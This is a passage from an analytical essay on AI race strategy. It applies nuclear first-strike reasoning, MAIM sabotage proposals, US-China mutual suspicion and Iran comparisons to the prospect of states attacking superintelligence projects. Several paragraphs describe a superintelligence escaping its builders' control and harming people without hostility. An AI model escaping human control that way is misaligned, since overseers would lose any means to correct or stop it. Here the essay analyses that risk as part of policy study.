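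A government that fully believes in the danger might still go ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why with a comparison to nuclear war. A first strike is worth making only if the prize exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if the enemy retaliates, and I is the cost of attacking. If π is 50%, I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize has to be worth more than 1,020. If D doubles, the figure rises to 2,020. More destructive weapons therefore give each side more reason to hold back.

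A more dangerous AI doesn't have this effect in a race. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers the full disaster too, so dropping out does not protect it. If the winner keeps control, the loser cannot retaliate, because under the model's assumptions the winner dominates it completely.

Suppose building a superintelligence carries a 20% chance of catastrophe whoever does it. A government that is certain its rival will build one faces that risk even if it stops, but if stopping would persuade the rival to stop too, then stopping removes the risk entirely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that no country is certain to race regardless of what its rival does, and that one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. They also doubt that the first to succeed would dominate everyone else, since the runner-up might be only slightly behind or might steal the leading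 model.

The argument about AI differs most from the 2002 argument on intentions. The Bush administration feared what a ruler would choose to do with a weapon. Rendall and colleagues emphasise that a superintelligence could do terrible harm without hating anyone, for instance by using up resources that people need. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. The AI's makers need not be hostile either, because they could fail to control it.

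If the danger is real, prevention matters more for AI than it did for Iraq. The United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb because it could still deter China from using it. After a superintelligence escaped control, governments might have no decisions left that a threat could influence, so a threat would have to stop the superintelligence from being built. Companies are already building more capable systems every year, so this would partly be compellence, which is harder than deterrence.

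The risk of an accident also makes the builder's character much less relevant, since a peaceful, law-abiding democracy could cause one just as a dictatorship could. To justify an attack, a government would need evidence about the technology, because proof that the builder was brutal or reckless would reveal little about whether the AI was safe. Character would still matter to anyone who mainly feared that a ruler would use a well-controlled superintelligence to dominate the world.

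### Each side's rogue

Washington could call weak countries "rogue states" without much fear of being called one itself. With AI, each leading power can plausibly describe the other as the aggressor. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches humans in every field. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Beijing could use Hendrycks and Khoja's argument to call an American project an act of war, while Washington could call a Chinese attack on that project unilateral and coercive.

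MIRI's draft treaty deals with this by putting the United States and China in charge together. The two would decide who was breaking the rules, at least until they admitted other members to the governing council. That would probably reduce the risk of war between them, but smaller countries might see it as an agreement between the owners of most of the world's AI to stop anyone else from catching up.

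Each power may also be wrong about the other's aims. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence, at least from its public words and actions. They point out that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. If American leaders race because they assume China is already racing, China may begin to race in response.

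Assurance could lower the risk of an attack here, as it could have in Iraq. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States try to convince its adversaries that it would not trample them even if AI gave it the power to. Even a modest increase in their confidence might keep them from starting a preventive war.

Delaney is less hopeful, because once the United States dominated everyone, nothing outside it could hold it to its promise. He suggests that it could train its AI models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that it would be willing to limit itself this way. The promise would also be harder to believe because the United States attacked Iran twice during negotiations. A government that found the promise worthless could conclude that caution would not save it, as did the Iranian leaders whom one analyst called "dead men walking".

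### No builder has faced this test

Historians can compare Saddam Hussein's private recordings with the warnings he received, but they have no similar record for AI builders. No country is known to have bombed a data centre to stop a superintelligence, and no government has publicly abandoned an AI project because a rival threatened to attack it. The arguments about MAIM rest on war games, personal estimates and comparisons with nuclear weapons.

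In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Five months later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a much larger war that left its most highly enriched uranium in place. If the comparison is good, it suggests that states might have to repeat attacks on an AI project and that the attacks could grow. But it may not be, because Iran's leaders were defending a programme they had built over decades, and a government might give up a company's data centre more easily.

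Companies run most of the leading AI projects, which makes it harder to apply what is known about dictators. Saddam and Kim treated their weapons as protection for their rule. A chief executive who stops a training run may lose customers to a competitor but doesn't risk being overthrown by a foreign army. Abecassis worries that governments will let their companies continue for fear of falling behind. But a government that changed its mind could order a company on its territory to stop, without threatening anyone abroad.
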